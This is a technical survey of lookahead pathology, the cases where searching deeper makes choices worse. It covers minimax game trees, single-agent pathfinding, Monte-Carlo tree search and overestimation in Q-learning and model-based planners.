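All these models assume a certain pattern of errors. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) looked for the effect in a game with actual rules and a sensible evaluator. Pearl had invented the game to study how efficiently programs search trees.

The game starts with a board on which each square independently contains a 1 or a 0. The first player splits the board down the middle and throws away one half. The second player splits the remaining half horizontally and throws away one part, and they alternate this way until one square is left. If it contains a 1, the player who made the last move wins. Otherwise the opponent wins.

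The game is fair only if the chance of a 1 is close to 0.382. With two squares left, the last player wins if either contains a 1, which has probability $1 - 0.618^2 = 0.618$. One move earlier, the opponent chooses between two such boards, so the last player has a forced win only if both boards are wins for the last player. That has probability $0.618^2 = 0.382$, the same as the chance that a single square contains a 1. In a long game, the last player almost always wins if the share of 1s is larger than this and almost never wins if it is smaller. Nau used 0.382 throughout.

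His evaluator counted the 1s on the board. This is reasonable, because a board with more 1s is more likely to be a forced win for the last player. Nau then calculated the exact chance that a search would make the right choice between a winning move and a losing one. With 15 moves left in the game, the results were:

| Search depth | Chance of choosing the right move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% |
| 4 | 56.8% |
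| 7 | 55.5% |
| 10 | 53.8% |
| 12 | 55.5% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 14 | 100% |

A program that looked 13 moves ahead did barely better than chance and worse than one that looked a single move ahead. The decline wasn't perfectly smooth, as the figure for depth 12 shows. At depth 14 the program made no mistakes because it scored boards of two squares, where a count of zero means a loss for the last player and any other count means a win.

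At depth 13, the program scored boards of four squares. When a player chooses directly between two such boards, the evaluator, which counts the 1s, picks the right one 94.7 percent of the time. But these scores became nearly useless when the program backed them up through the tree.

Nau checked the calculations by simulating 3,200 random games for each length from 3 to 14 moves. The simulated figures were within 4 percent of the calculated ones. He couldn't extend the calculation to 16 moves, because the computer crashed after about 48 hours of processing.

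Short games behaved differently. With seven moves left, deeper search raised the chance of a right choice from 76.5 percent at depth 1 to 80.6 percent at depth 5. In his 1983 paper, Nau repeated the seven-move simulation with boards that players split into more than two parts:

| Parts per split | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.2% | 77.7% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 66.6% | 65.3% | 62.4% |
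| 5 | 59.4% | 55.9% | 53.8% |

Splitting the board into three parts was enough to make deeper search harmful, as one would expect from Beal's growth factors. The evaluator doesn't meet the conditions of Nau's 1983 theorem, because a lost board can never contain only 1s and so never gets the highest score. The theorem's conditions are therefore sufficient for pathology but not necessary.

### What the models assume

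The recursion used the same 10 percent error rate regardless of search depth. In many games, positions closer to the end might be easier to judge, so deeper searches would start from more accurate scores. With two moves per position, small errors would have to fall by at least 19 percent with each extra level to outweigh the growth factor of 1.24. With ten moves, they would have to fall by about 49 percent. According to Nau's summary of Pearl's analysis, the reduction must exceed 50 percent per level for one class of games and a wide range of evaluators.

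The board-splitting evaluator improves toward the end of the game, but too slowly for most of it. When a program searches one move ahead, its rate of wrong choices falls by 3 percent between 15 and 14 moves from the end, by 17 percent between 7 and 6, and by 46 percent between 4 and 3. This roughly fits the finding that deeper search helps in short games and harms in long ones.

Both the recursion and Nau's theorem also treat positions as either won or lost, so any error that matters reverses a correct verdict. In a game with many possible results, a small scoring error might lead only to a slightly worse move. But increasing the number of possible scores is not enough to prevent pathology. Nau's theorem allows any finite number of scores, and the evaluator for the board-splitting game could return thousands of different counts on the larger boards.

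Whether minimax search amplifies errors also depends on how balanced the game is. If one player has a forced win from almost every position, comparing positions filters out many errors instead of amplifying them. In Lim and Lee's account of the two-move model, where nearly every position at a given level is won, the search corrects missed wins at that level as long as they affect fewer than 38.2 percent of the won positions. Amplification is therefore a problem mainly for close decisions, where a player most needs the search.

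The remaining assumption is independence. In the board-splitting game, the squares in one half of the board give no information about the squares in the other half, so a position can be lost even if all its neighbors are won. Kaindl objected that this is unrealistic for chess, where a move changes only a small part of the position. Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko describe two common explanations of why chess programs avoid pathology in *Search Versus Knowledge*: neighboring positions are similar, and a game can end early in many ways.

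To test the effect of similarity among squares, Nau kept the rules and the evaluator the same and changed only how he filled the board. He gave every branch of the game tree a value of +1 or −1 at random and added up the values along the path to each final square. A square got a 1 if its total was positive and a 0 otherwise, so squares that shared most of their path tended to have the same value. With 14 moves left, increasing the search depth from 1 to 12 raised the chance of choosing the right move from 87.7 percent to 98.1 percent. In the original game, the same increase in depth lowered it from 60.1 percent to 50.1 percent.

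## Why deeper search usually helps in real games

Chess and checkers programs got stronger as faster computers let them search deeper, so the models that predict pathology must leave out something these games have. Researchers have offered four main explanations: neighboring positions have similar values, games can end early, positions can have many values between a win and a loss, and scoring errors do less damage deeper in the tree.

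### Similar neighbors

Don Beal, and separately Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, proposed the first explanation in 1982. According to Sadikov and colleagues, both papers argued that in real games, sibling positions (those reachable in one move from the same position) tend to have similar true values. For example, a chess player who is a rook ahead is usually still a rook ahead after most available moves.

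In the two-move error model, backing up small errors over two levels multiplies them by twice the share of won positions with exactly one winning move. Clustering helps because it lowers this share. When siblings tend to have the same value, more of the won positions have two winning moves. Once the share falls below a half, errors shrink as the program backs them up. With $B$ moves per position, the share has to fall below $1/B$.

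Nau's board-splitting games with similar neighboring squares behave as this predicts, even when players split the board into more parts. With five parts and seven moves left, searching five moves ahead instead of one raised the share of right choices from 96.9 to 99.8 percent. The same change had lowered that share when the squares were independent. *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) describes a related result, in which Nau changed a pathological class of games so that players could reach a position by more than one route, and the pathology disappeared. Sibling positions in such games can share some of their successors, which limits how much the siblings can differ.

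Judea Pearl accepted that similarity removes pathology from such models, but *Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) reports that he doubted real games have enough similarity. The $1/B$ condition gives his doubt some support, because in a game with forty moves per position, it allows fewer than one won position in forty to depend on a single move. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) measured how often moves other than the best one lose a won chess position, using the engine Stockfish to judge samples of about 20,000 positions. In 40 to 50 percent of the positions, more than nine tenths of the alternatives to the best move gave the win away. They ignored draws and counted any positive score as a win, so many of these "wins" may have been slight advantages that are easy to lose. Later in the game, the positions split into two groups,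 one where nearly every move kept the win and one where nearly every alternative to the best move lost it.

### Games that end early

Pearl himself attributed the benefit of deeper search to traps, which are moves that end the game abruptly. The program can score a finished game exactly, and a deeper search reaches more finished games. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* cites a proof that a pathological tree stops being pathological if every position ends the game with a probability above some threshold.

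The error model gives a rough idea of that threshold. Suppose a share $t$ of positions are like checkmate: the game is over, and the player whose turn it is has lost. If the program always recognizes these positions, and $w$ is the share of positions that are won, then

$$w = (1-t)(1-w^B),$$

and small errors on the other positions grow by a factor of $B(1-t)w^{B-1}$ per level. That factor is below one when

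$$t > 1 - \frac{(B+1)^{1-1/B}}{B}.$$

The threshold is about 13 percent of positions when each position has two or ten moves, and 7 percent when each has forty. Traps help because scoring errors can't make a player miss an immediate win. But if 7 percent of positions were checkmate and each position had forty moves, a player could deliver mate immediately in more than nine positions out of ten. Immediate mates are much less common than that in chess, so traps alone can't explain why deeper search works there.

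Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, points out that an unfinished game can also serve as a trap if the evaluator recognizes the position as a forced win or loss. In the board-splitting game, a full row of 1s guarantees a win for the player who splits horizontally, since the opponent's vertical cuts can only shorten the row. Abramson added this pattern and two others to the evaluator that counts 1s. He then tested players who looked several moves ahead against one who saw only the next move, with 100 random games at each depth. The new evaluator eliminated the pathology in every setting where the original had shown it.

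The new evaluator also did better in a 12-move game that was too small for pathology. When the search looked ten levels ahead on the first turn, the new evaluator won 90 of 100 games, compared with 66 for the original. Small boards are more likely to contain a complete row, so the patterns also made the evaluator more accurate toward the end of the game. The experiment therefore supports two explanations, traps and errors that shrink with depth.

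### Values between winning and losing

In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek built a model in which deeper search helped, even without similarity or traps. He kept Beal's independent positions but gave each one a real number as its true value, with zero dividing wins from losses. The evaluator's error was normally distributed noise of the same size at every depth.

*Why Minimax Works*, a 2005 paper by Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, explains that true values are further apart at lower levels of the tree. Each maximum or minimum taken on the way up removes extreme values, so the values become more alike toward the top. An error of a given size can easily change which player the evaluator judges to be winning when a position is nearly even, but not when one player is far ahead. The evaluator therefore misjudges the winner less often at greater depth, even though its errors are no smaller.

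In a balanced tree with two moves per position, the share of positions close to the dividing line falls by a factor of 1.24 with each extra level. Small errors grow by the same factor at each level as the program backs them up, so the two effects cancel. This holds for any number of moves $B$ per position, since both factors equal $Bw^{B-1}$.

Another effect makes deeper search better than shallower search, not just as good. When two siblings have similar true values, the higher of their scores varies less than either score does alone. If both true values are zero and the errors are standard normal, the higher score has a standard deviation of 0.83. It is also 0.56 too high on average, which is the optimizer's curse. But the program compares it with other backed-up scores that have a similar bias, so the bias has little effect on the choice. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study by Sadikov,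 Bratko and Kononenko of chess endgames with a king and rook against a king. Backed-up scores could become less accurate with depth while the choice of move improved, because the bias was similar across positions.

Selection bias sometimes even helps. The Chessprogramming wiki cites *Random Evaluations in Chess* (1994), which found that deeper search improves play even if the program scores the frontier positions at random. A likely reason is that the highest of many random numbers tends to exceed the highest of a few. The backed-up scores then favor positions where the program has many moves and the opponent has few, which is usually an advantage in chess.

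Researchers have disagreed about how much the number of possible scores matters. Bratko and Gams, and Pearl, concluded early on that having more than two doesn't prevent pathology, but in 1998 Anton Scheucher and Hermann Kaindl found in simulations that it sharply reduced errors at greater depths. In Luštrek's model the pathology returns if there are too few possible scores, because minimax discards the extremes until only two are left. According to Wilson and colleagues, Luštrek, Gams and Bratko later found that the number needed to avoid pathology grew exponentially with the number of moves if sibling positions had independent values, but stayed fairly low if those values were scattered around the parent's. Most chess evaluators have thousands of possible scores.

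Luštrek's explanation requires that some positions are more clearly won than others and that the evaluator rarely misjudges the clearly won ones. A finely graded score isn't enough if the true values have only two grades, as in the board-splitting game, where a board with many 1s can still be a loss.

### Pathology in real games

Chess combines similar sibling positions, early endings and graded scores, so results from chess can't show which of them matters most. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) varied the main factors separately in artificial game trees. They divided the share of right decisions at one depth by the share one level deeper, so a ratio above one meant pathology. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, pathology was more likely and more severe with more moves per position, fewer possible scores, and less local similarity (a weaker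 correlation between the true values of nearby positions). In *Pathology in Minimax Searching*, Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues varied the same three factors together and found the same trends.

Nau and colleagues treat two other explanations as forms of local similarity. One is that several routes can lead to the same position, and the other is that the evaluator scores some positions unusually reliably. This makes the theory simpler but makes local similarity harder to test as a separate cause.

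They then looked at real games:

| Game | Finding |
|---|---|
| Two chess endgames | Deeper search helped overall, but 5.5 to 9.2 percent of positions were pathological |
| 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player | 19.7 percent of positions were pathological |
| Kalah, with enough moves per position | Pathology persisted throughout the game |

In kalah, players move seeds around a row of pits and try to collect more than their opponent. The experimenters changed the rules so that every game lasted a fixed number of moves and players could choose an empty pit on their turn. The first change removed early endings, which may help prevent pathology in other games. The result therefore shows that a game with real pieces and a sensible evaluator can be pathological, but not that ordinary kalah is.

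Zuckerman and colleagues argue that every interesting game has some pathological positions. They reason that errors start to grow at lost positions, and that the same player would always win a game with no lost positions. Deeper search can therefore work better over a whole game and still do worse at some positions.

### When the search averages scores

Many newer programs, including AlphaGo, use Monte-Carlo tree search, which averages scores instead of backing up the highest or lowest. The search adds one position to the tree at a time. It starts from the current position $s$ and chooses the move to the position $s'$ that maximizes

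$$\bar Q(s') + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s')}},$$

where $\bar Q$ is the average score so far for the player to move, $n$ counts visits, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. It repeats this until it reaches a new position, scores that position, and adds the score to the average of every position along the path. Promising moves get more visits and so count for more in the averages. In the version called UCT, which uses this formula, the search eventually finds the best move, as Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006. That proof doesn't guarantee that the choice improves steadily along the way.

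Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on artificial games in which every position is won or lost. In a lost position, every move loses. In a won position, one move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate. At $\gamma = 0$ every move from a won position keeps the win, and at $\gamma = 1$ only one does.

Averages lose information in these games because good and bad moves lead to similar mixtures of positions. Compare a right move with a wrong one. Among the positions $n$ levels below each, the share won for the program is higher after the right move by $k^n$, where

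$$k = 1 - \gamma\left(1 - \frac{1}{B}\right).$$

With two moves, the difference after ten levels is only 0.1 percentage points when $\gamma = 1$ but still 5.6 points when $\gamma = 0.5$.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that when $\gamma = 1$, more search can lead UCT to make worse choices even if it scores every position perfectly. The proof requires an exploration constant $c \ge \sqrt{N^3/(2\ln N)}$ for a search of $N$ positions, which is about 330 when $N = 100$. A value this high makes UCT explore almost evenly, so it builds the tree level by level and the averages become nearly equal.

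Their experiments found pathology at much lower values of $c$. For each setting, they generated 500 games, each 50 moves deep, and increased the search from 10 to 100,000 iterations. The evaluator sampled randomly from the scores Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions. With $\gamma = 1$, long searches chose worse moves than short ones at every exploration setting, number of available moves and evaluator tested. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this happened mainly when there were many available moves and the search explored them evenly, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it almost vanished. Ordinary minimax was also pathological in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

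These games have almost none of the features that might protect chess from pathology. They rarely end within reach of the search, the evaluator is no more accurate at lower levels, and a high critical rate makes sibling positions differ in value. The evaluator gives many different scores, although a position has only two possible true values. Nguyen and Ramanujan found few signs of pathology when they ran UCT on Pearl's board-splitting games, but those trees had to be small enough to fit in memory. They did not settle whether UCT is ever pathological in a real game.

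### Other ways to back up scores

Minimax treats estimates as if they were exact, which Abramson calls "a cardinal sin of statistics". Pearl suggested treating each score as the probability $p_i$ that the program can force a win from that position. If the opponent is about to move, the program wins only if every reply leaves it winning. If the program is about to move, it needs only one winning move. Assuming that the positions are independent, the two probabilities are

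$$\prod_i p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i).$$

This product rule can prefer a different move from minimax:

| Move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | Minimax | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 |

Minimax chooses B because B's worst reply is better than A's, while the product rule chooses A because B gives the opponent two fairly good chances to refute it.

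In the board-splitting game with 12 moves left, Nau found that searching ten moves ahead instead of one lowered minimax's share of right choices from 63.3 to 51.7 percent but raised the product rule's from 62.1 to 68.4 percent. In the games with similar squares, the two methods were within about 1.3 percent of each other at every depth.

The product rule didn't win many more games, though. When Nau played the two methods against each other in ten-move games, the product rule won 47.8 to 54.0 percent of games at the depths where the players could differ. Even with an evaluator that gave better probabilities, it never won more than 54.9 percent. For much of each game both players chose about equally well, and a player who benefits from an opponent's mistake can lose the advantage by making one too.

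The product rule's main weakness is that it assumes independence. If two replies each leave the program with a 0.5 chance of winning, and the two positions are always won or lost together, the combined chance is 0.5, but the product rule gives 0.25. Wilson and colleagues also found that the product rule was itself pathological in the board-splitting game with an artificial evaluator that reversed the true result at random 10 percent of the time.

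Wilson and colleagues proposed error-minimizing minimax, which tracks an estimated error rate for each verdict. At each position, the program compares the estimated error rates of scoring the position directly and of searching below it, then keeps the more reliable verdict. Suppose direct scoring is wrong 10 percent of the time. If both moves seem to lose, the searched verdict is wrong whenever either label is wrong, which happens 19 percent of the time, so the program keeps the direct score. If one move seems to win and the other to lose, the searched verdict is wrong only 9 percent of the time, so the program keeps it. In their worked example, this method reduces the estimated error at the top of a two-level tree from 17.3 to 9.1 percent.

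Zuckerman and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 board-splitting games with an evaluator that was wrong 20 percent of the time. At depth 7 it made over 20 percent more correct decisions than minimax, although its accuracy fell slightly at depth 9 because it sometimes misjudged which positions were lost. On boards that mixed independent squares with similar ones, using the evaluator based on counting squares, the method beat minimax only when at least about half of the squares were independent. It also beat minimax at kalah at every depth tested, with an assumed error rate of 0.2 that the experimenters found by trial and error.

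Those comparisons gave both methods the same depth, which favors error-minimizing minimax. Ordinary minimax saves time by using alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that can't affect its choice. Error-minimizing minimax needs those branches to calculate its error rates, so ordinary minimax could search deeper in the same time. The new method also assumes that errors are independent, but an evaluator that misjudges a position will often misjudge the positions that follow it.

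Eric Baum and Warren Smith went further in *A Bayesian Approach to Relevance in Game Playing* (1997) by backing up a whole probability distribution for each position's value. If $F_i(x)$ is the probability that move $i$ is worth at most $x$, and the moves are independent, then the best of them is worth at most $x$ with probability

$$F(x) = \prod_i F_i(x).$$

Suppose a player must choose between a position worth exactly 0.4 and one that offers two moves, each with an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Minimax values the second position at 0. But if the player will know which move is better by the time they have to choose one, that position is worth 0.56 on average and is the better one to enter. If the player won't learn anything more, it is worth 0. A method that values it at 0.56 can therefore overvalue uncertain positions when the player gains no new information before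 reaching them.

### What to check in a new domain

Someone who wants to know whether deeper search will help in some other domain could check the following:

- Does the share of right choices rise with depth on problems whose answers are known? Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting performance against the amount of search. Close decisions deserve a separate plot, since the chess endgames had pathological positions even though deeper search helped on average.
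- How many options are there at each step, and how often does success depend on just one of them? With $B$ options and independent errors of constant size, trouble starts when more than about $1/B$ of the winnable positions have a single winning option.
- Do neighboring options have similar true values? If they also share the evaluator's errors, those errors will partly cancel when the program compares them.
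- Does the search reach exact answers before its depth limit, and does the evaluator recognize them?
- How quickly do wrong verdicts become rarer toward the end of the search? In the balanced win-or-loss model, the error rate has to fall by at least 19 percent per level with two options and 49 percent with ten.
- Are some options clearly better than others, or is each one simply right or wrong? If the leading options tie more and more often as the search deepens, the scores are losing information.
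- Does the rule for backing up scores take the highest, average them or multiply probabilities? Multiplying requires independence, and averaging works badly if good and bad options lead to similar mixtures of outcomes.

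## Looking ahead without an opponent

In a game tree, minimax takes the lowest score at every second level, which removes many of the inflated scores. A program that plans a route or solves a sliding puzzle has no opponent, so it backs up the highest score at every level, and the root's score is the highest on the frontier.

### When every level takes the maximum

With $B$ options at each step, a search $d$ steps deep compares $B^d$ frontier nodes, so searching deeper inflates the root's score just as searching wider does. Suppose there are ten options at each step, all paths are equally good, and the frontier scores have independent standard normal errors. The root's score is then too high by 1.54 on average after one step, 2.51 after two and 3.24 after three. The earlier bound on the largest of $n$ errors becomes $\sqrt{2d \ln B}$, so the overestimate grows no faster than the square root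 of the depth.

If the overestimate is the same for every first move, it doesn't affect the program's choice. Suppose one first move leads to 64 frontier nodes worth 1 each, and another leads to 64 nodes worth 0 each. The best frontier score after either move is too high by 2.34 on average. Scoring the two moves directly picks the better one 76 percent of the time, while comparing their best frontier scores picks it 94 percent of the time. Deeper search helps here because the highest of 64 scores varies less than a single score does.

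Now suppose the better move leads to only 4 nodes worth 1 each, while the worse move still leads to 64 worth 0 each. The best score after the better move averages $1 + 1.03 = 2.03$, but the best score after the worse move averages 2.34. The program picks the better move with probability

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} 4\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^3\,\Phi(x+1)^{64}\,dx \approx 0.35 .$$

Here $x$ is the largest error among the 4 nodes, and $\Phi(x+1)^{64}$ is the probability that all 64 other scores fall below $x+1$.

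A tree with these numbers arises if every node after the better move has two continuations and every node after the worse move has eight:

| Steps searched beyond the first move | Nodes after the better move | Nodes after the worse move | Chance of choosing the better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 76% |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 56% |
| 2 | 4 | 64 | 35% |
| 3 | 8 | 512 | 19% |

This is lookahead pathology, and the optimizer's curse is its only cause. The move with more continuations has its estimated value inflated more, and the difference grows with search depth.

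Having more continuations can also be a real advantage. If the true values varied around 1 after the first move and around 0 after the second, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best of the first move's 4 nodes would be worth 2.03 on average and the best of the second move's 64 would be worth 2.34. A program that could identify the best nodes would then be right to prefer the second move. Averaging the scores after each move picks the better move 97 percent of the time when all the nodes after a given move are equally good, but it would miss this advantage when they aren't. The right correction depends on how reliable the scores are, because extra continuations are valuable only when the nodes really differ.

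### Small trees that mislead a search

Bulitko, Li and colleagues (2003) were the first to demonstrate pathology without an opponent, in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search*. They used a small artificial tree in which the scores estimate costs, so lower is better. The scores were admissible and consistent, the two usual standards for such estimates. Admissible means that they never exceeded the true cost, and consistent here means that the estimated total cost never fell as the path got longer.

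The better first move in the tree has a true cost of 1, and the other has a true cost of 1.02. Searching one level deep picks the wrong move 46.1 percent of the time, and searching two levels deep raises that to 48.6 percent. Luštrek, in *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, traced the increase to the continuations. The better move has one good continuation and one much worse one, while the other move has two that cost almost the same. The deeper search raises the estimates for both moves toward their true costs. But the program keeps the lower of the two estimates after each move, and two similar continuations give two chances of a low estimate. The wrong move's estimate therefore rises less, which makes the two moves harder to tell apart.

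Luštrek checked this explanation by changing one continuation at a time. Making the better move's bad continuation even worse raised the two-level error to 50.7 percent, slightly worse than chance. Making one of the wrong move's continuations clearly worse lowered it to 39.1 percent, which removed the pathology. He then generated 100,000 random trees with two levels and two options at each node. Consistent estimates reduced the pathology most, and admissible ones helped only in some cases.

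The ties that Nau found in minimax trees can also arise here if an evaluator has only a few possible scores. Suppose 1 percent of frontier nodes get the highest score. A first move with 500 frontier nodes below it then gets that score with probability $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3 percent, so the search can hardly distinguish between first moves. Tavčar (2012), in *Analysis of a Single-Agent Search*, had to limit the share of top values when he built trees that take the maximum at every level. He generated 10,000 trees for each combination of settings. The number of options, the number of possible scores and the similarity of sibling nodes had the same effects as in minimax trees, and similarity mattered most.

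### Finding paths on game maps

In artificial trees, the experimenter decides how much pathology to build in. Luštrek and Bulitko's *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding* instead tested 1,000 route-finding problems on five maps from commercial computer games. The program looks $d$ moves ahead, estimates the remaining distance from each frontier square as if there were no obstacles, moves to the most promising square and searches again. After each search, it raises its estimate for the starting square if that estimate was too low. These updates eventually lead it around obstacles that extend beyond its lookahead.

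The average path was shortest at depth 1, with a length of 175. It rose to about 226 at depths 2 to 5 and was still 187 at depth 10. Choosing the best depth for each problem would have shortened the average path to 108, but this is an ideal, because it requires solving every problem at all ten depths first. On one map with a fixed goal, though, storing a suitable depth for each of just 58 regions gave paths 33 percent shorter than the best fixed depth did.

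In a follow-up, *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko used 1,000 longer problems and looked for causes. They called a problem pathological if the share of wrong moves increased at least once as the depth went from 1 to 10. This criterion is easy to meet, and Luštrek describes the pathology in pathfinding as common but not very strong.

| Test | Pathological problems |
|---|---|
| Normal search | 93.7% |
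| Errors measured without the updated estimates | 70.4% |
| New search after every move | 34.7% |
| First moves only, from the squares the program had visited, without updates | 23.2% |
| First moves only, from random squares, without updates | 16.9% |

The largest reduction came from searching after every move. Normally, the program searches to depth $d$ and then walks $d$ moves before it searches again, so a deeper search commits it to more moves at once. Searching after every move shortened paths by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 at depths above 1, but the program examined up to 4.5 times as many squares per problem.

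The updates also favored shallow searches, because a program that searches only a short distance ahead returns to the same squares more often and so benefits more from the estimates it has corrected. Most of the pathology on these maps therefore had little to do with picking the most inflated score on a larger frontier. When Luštrek and Bulitko tested individual squares without updates, only 3.9 percent were pathological.

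### Scores that err in one direction

Luštrek and Bulitko suspected that the optimizer's curse contributed. Ignoring obstacles makes every distance estimate too short or exactly right, and a search for the shortest route favors the squares with the largest underestimates. A deeper search chooses from more squares, so it is likely to find a larger underestimate.

Reversing the direction of the errors reverses this effect. Suppose $n$ options are equally good and the size of each error follows an exponential distribution with mean one. If every error makes its option look better, the winner has the largest of the $n$ errors, which averages

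$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n ,$$

or 2.9 for 10 options and 5.2 for 100. If every error makes its option look worse, the winner has the smallest error, which averages $1/n$, or 0.1 for 10 options and 0.01 for 100. The winner's score then becomes more accurate as the search gets wider. The proof of the optimizer's curse doesn't apply, because it requires an unbiased score for the best option.

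Researchers call distance estimates optimistic if they are never too long and pessimistic if they are never too short. To compare the two, Luštrek and Bulitko calculated the true distances and reversed the sign of every error. The share of pathological problems fell only from 93.7 to 86.1 percent, but the paths became 3.8 to 7.2 times shorter and nearly optimal. The share of problems in which the path lengthened at four or more of the nine increases in search depth rose from 18 to 55 percent. With paths this close to optimal, many of the increases in length were probably small.

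The sliding-tile 8-puzzle gives clearer evidence. In *Search Pathology of 8-Puzzle*, Piltaver, Luštrek and Gams calculated the exact number of moves needed to solve the puzzle from each of its 181,440 solvable positions, then added random errors to most of these numbers. They compared the share of wrong moves after searching five levels deep and after searching one. Pessimistic estimates produced the least pathology, optimistic ones the most, and estimates with errors in both directions fell in between. With errors in both directions, deeper search helped if the evaluator had ten or more possible scores and hurt if it had fewer. Tavčar found the same ranking of the three kinds of estimate in 10,000 computer-generated mazes.

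Designers usually prefer optimistic estimates because they guarantee a shortest path when a method such as A* searches all the way to the goal, but this guarantee doesn't hold when the search stops early. However, the pessimistic estimates in these experiments came from adding errors to known answers, and a designer who doesn't know the answers can't easily build an evaluator whose estimates are never too optimistic.

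### Learning from a maximum

The evaluators in these experiments were mostly fixed formulas with artificial noise. Luštrek mentions that Bulitko also observed pathology in the 8-puzzle when a neural network supplied the estimates. Training an evaluator on the highest of its own scores adds a further complication.

Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, works this way. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, the program moves its estimate toward the target

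$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') ,$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one that gives later rewards less weight. Even if the errors in the estimates average zero, the maximum makes the target too high.

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz analyzed this bias in 1993. If $m$ actions are equally good and their errors are spread evenly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the largest error averages $b = \epsilon(m-1)/(m+1)$, so a single update adds $\gamma b$ to the estimate. The next update, for the state before that one, takes its maximum over estimates that are already inflated. If errors of this size persist in every state, the average overestimate $\delta$ settles where

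$$\delta = \gamma(\delta + b), \qquad \delta = \frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma} .$$

With ten actions, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the overestimate in Q-learning reaches 7.4, because new errors enter at every step and the overestimates add up. In a search tree with the same errors, the root's score could be at most 1 too high, because errors enter only at the frontier.

Hado van Hasselt's double Q-learning, from 2010, reduces the bias with two estimators, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, trained on different experiences. To update $Q_A$, the program picks the next action that $Q_A$ rates highest but takes that action's value from $Q_B$. This is the earlier remedy of re-scoring the winner with an estimator whose errors are independent. It can make the target too low, because the target should be the value of the best action, but $Q_A$ sometimes picks an inferior one, which $Q_B$ then scores without bias.

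Large overestimates still occur in recent systems. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined TD-MPC2, a program for controlling simulated robots. TD-MPC2 learns to predict the results of its actions, plans a few steps ahead with those predictions, and uses a learned value function to score the state at the end of each plan. Compared with the average return over 100 episodes, the learned values were 15 percent too high for a simple hopping robot, 231 percent too high for a trotting dog, and 746 and 2,159 percent too high for two humanoid tasks.

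They attribute part of this to the planner. A program that follows its own value estimates soon visits an overrated state, which exposes the mistake. A planner that looks ahead often finds a better route and never visits that state, so the mistake stays in the value function and leads to bad choices when the program starts from somewhere else. Better search can therefore make the value function's errors last longer. Training the program to stay closer to actions the planner had tried improved its performance, especially on the humanoid tasks.

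Learned values can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested TD-MPC2's value function on the actions of a much stronger program and found that the function underestimated them. A version trained without planning gave almost the same value to every episode. Training with the planner made the errors much smaller, probably because the planner had tried a wider range of actions. An evaluator can therefore overrate the actions its own program tends to choose and underrate better ones that were missing from its training data.

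### How far to plan with a learned model

A program that learns the rules of its environment makes mistakes about what will happen as well as about how good the outcome will be. Each prediction becomes the input for the next one, so small errors build up over a long plan. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes another danger, which is that a planner will exploit these errors and prefer plans that could never succeed.

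In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that a program with little data can do better by planning for a shorter horizon than the one it will be judged on. A shorter horizon leaves fewer policies that could look optimal, so the program is less likely to pick one that looks best only because of errors in its model. The best horizon gets longer as the program gathers more data.

Worst-case theory doesn't fully capture this trade-off. Lin and colleagues give an upper limit on how far a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead can fall short of the best possible performance. The part due to errors in the value function is proportional to

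$$\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor falls from 99 at one step to 16 at six steps and 4.5 at twenty. The part of the bound due to model errors is the same at every horizon if rewards can take their full range of values. The bound therefore always gets smaller as plans get longer, but in experiments longer plans often don't perform better.

*HaM-World* (2026) tested the horizon separately by training a planner for simulated robots and then changing only how far ahead it looked. The planner normally looks six steps ahead:

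| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best horizon | Return at best horizon | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |

The decline could have causes besides model error. The planner compared the same number of candidate plans at every horizon, so it searched the twenty-step plans much less thoroughly. It had also gathered its training data while planning six steps ahead.

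The size of the prediction error doesn't explain the pattern either. Between 5 and 20 steps, the error grew about sixfold in the reacher task and eightfold in the finger task, but performance at 20 steps was 16 percent below normal in one and 86 percent below in the other. A planner only needs to rank plans in the right order. If no score is off by more than $\epsilon$, the chosen plan can be at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best one, and it may be no worse at all if the errors don't change the order. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tested this idea by adding noise to different parts of a model's predictions. Noise in features that mattered for the decision made deeper search perform worse, because each extra step gave the noise another chance to change the predicted outcome. Noise in irrelevant features didn't have this effect.

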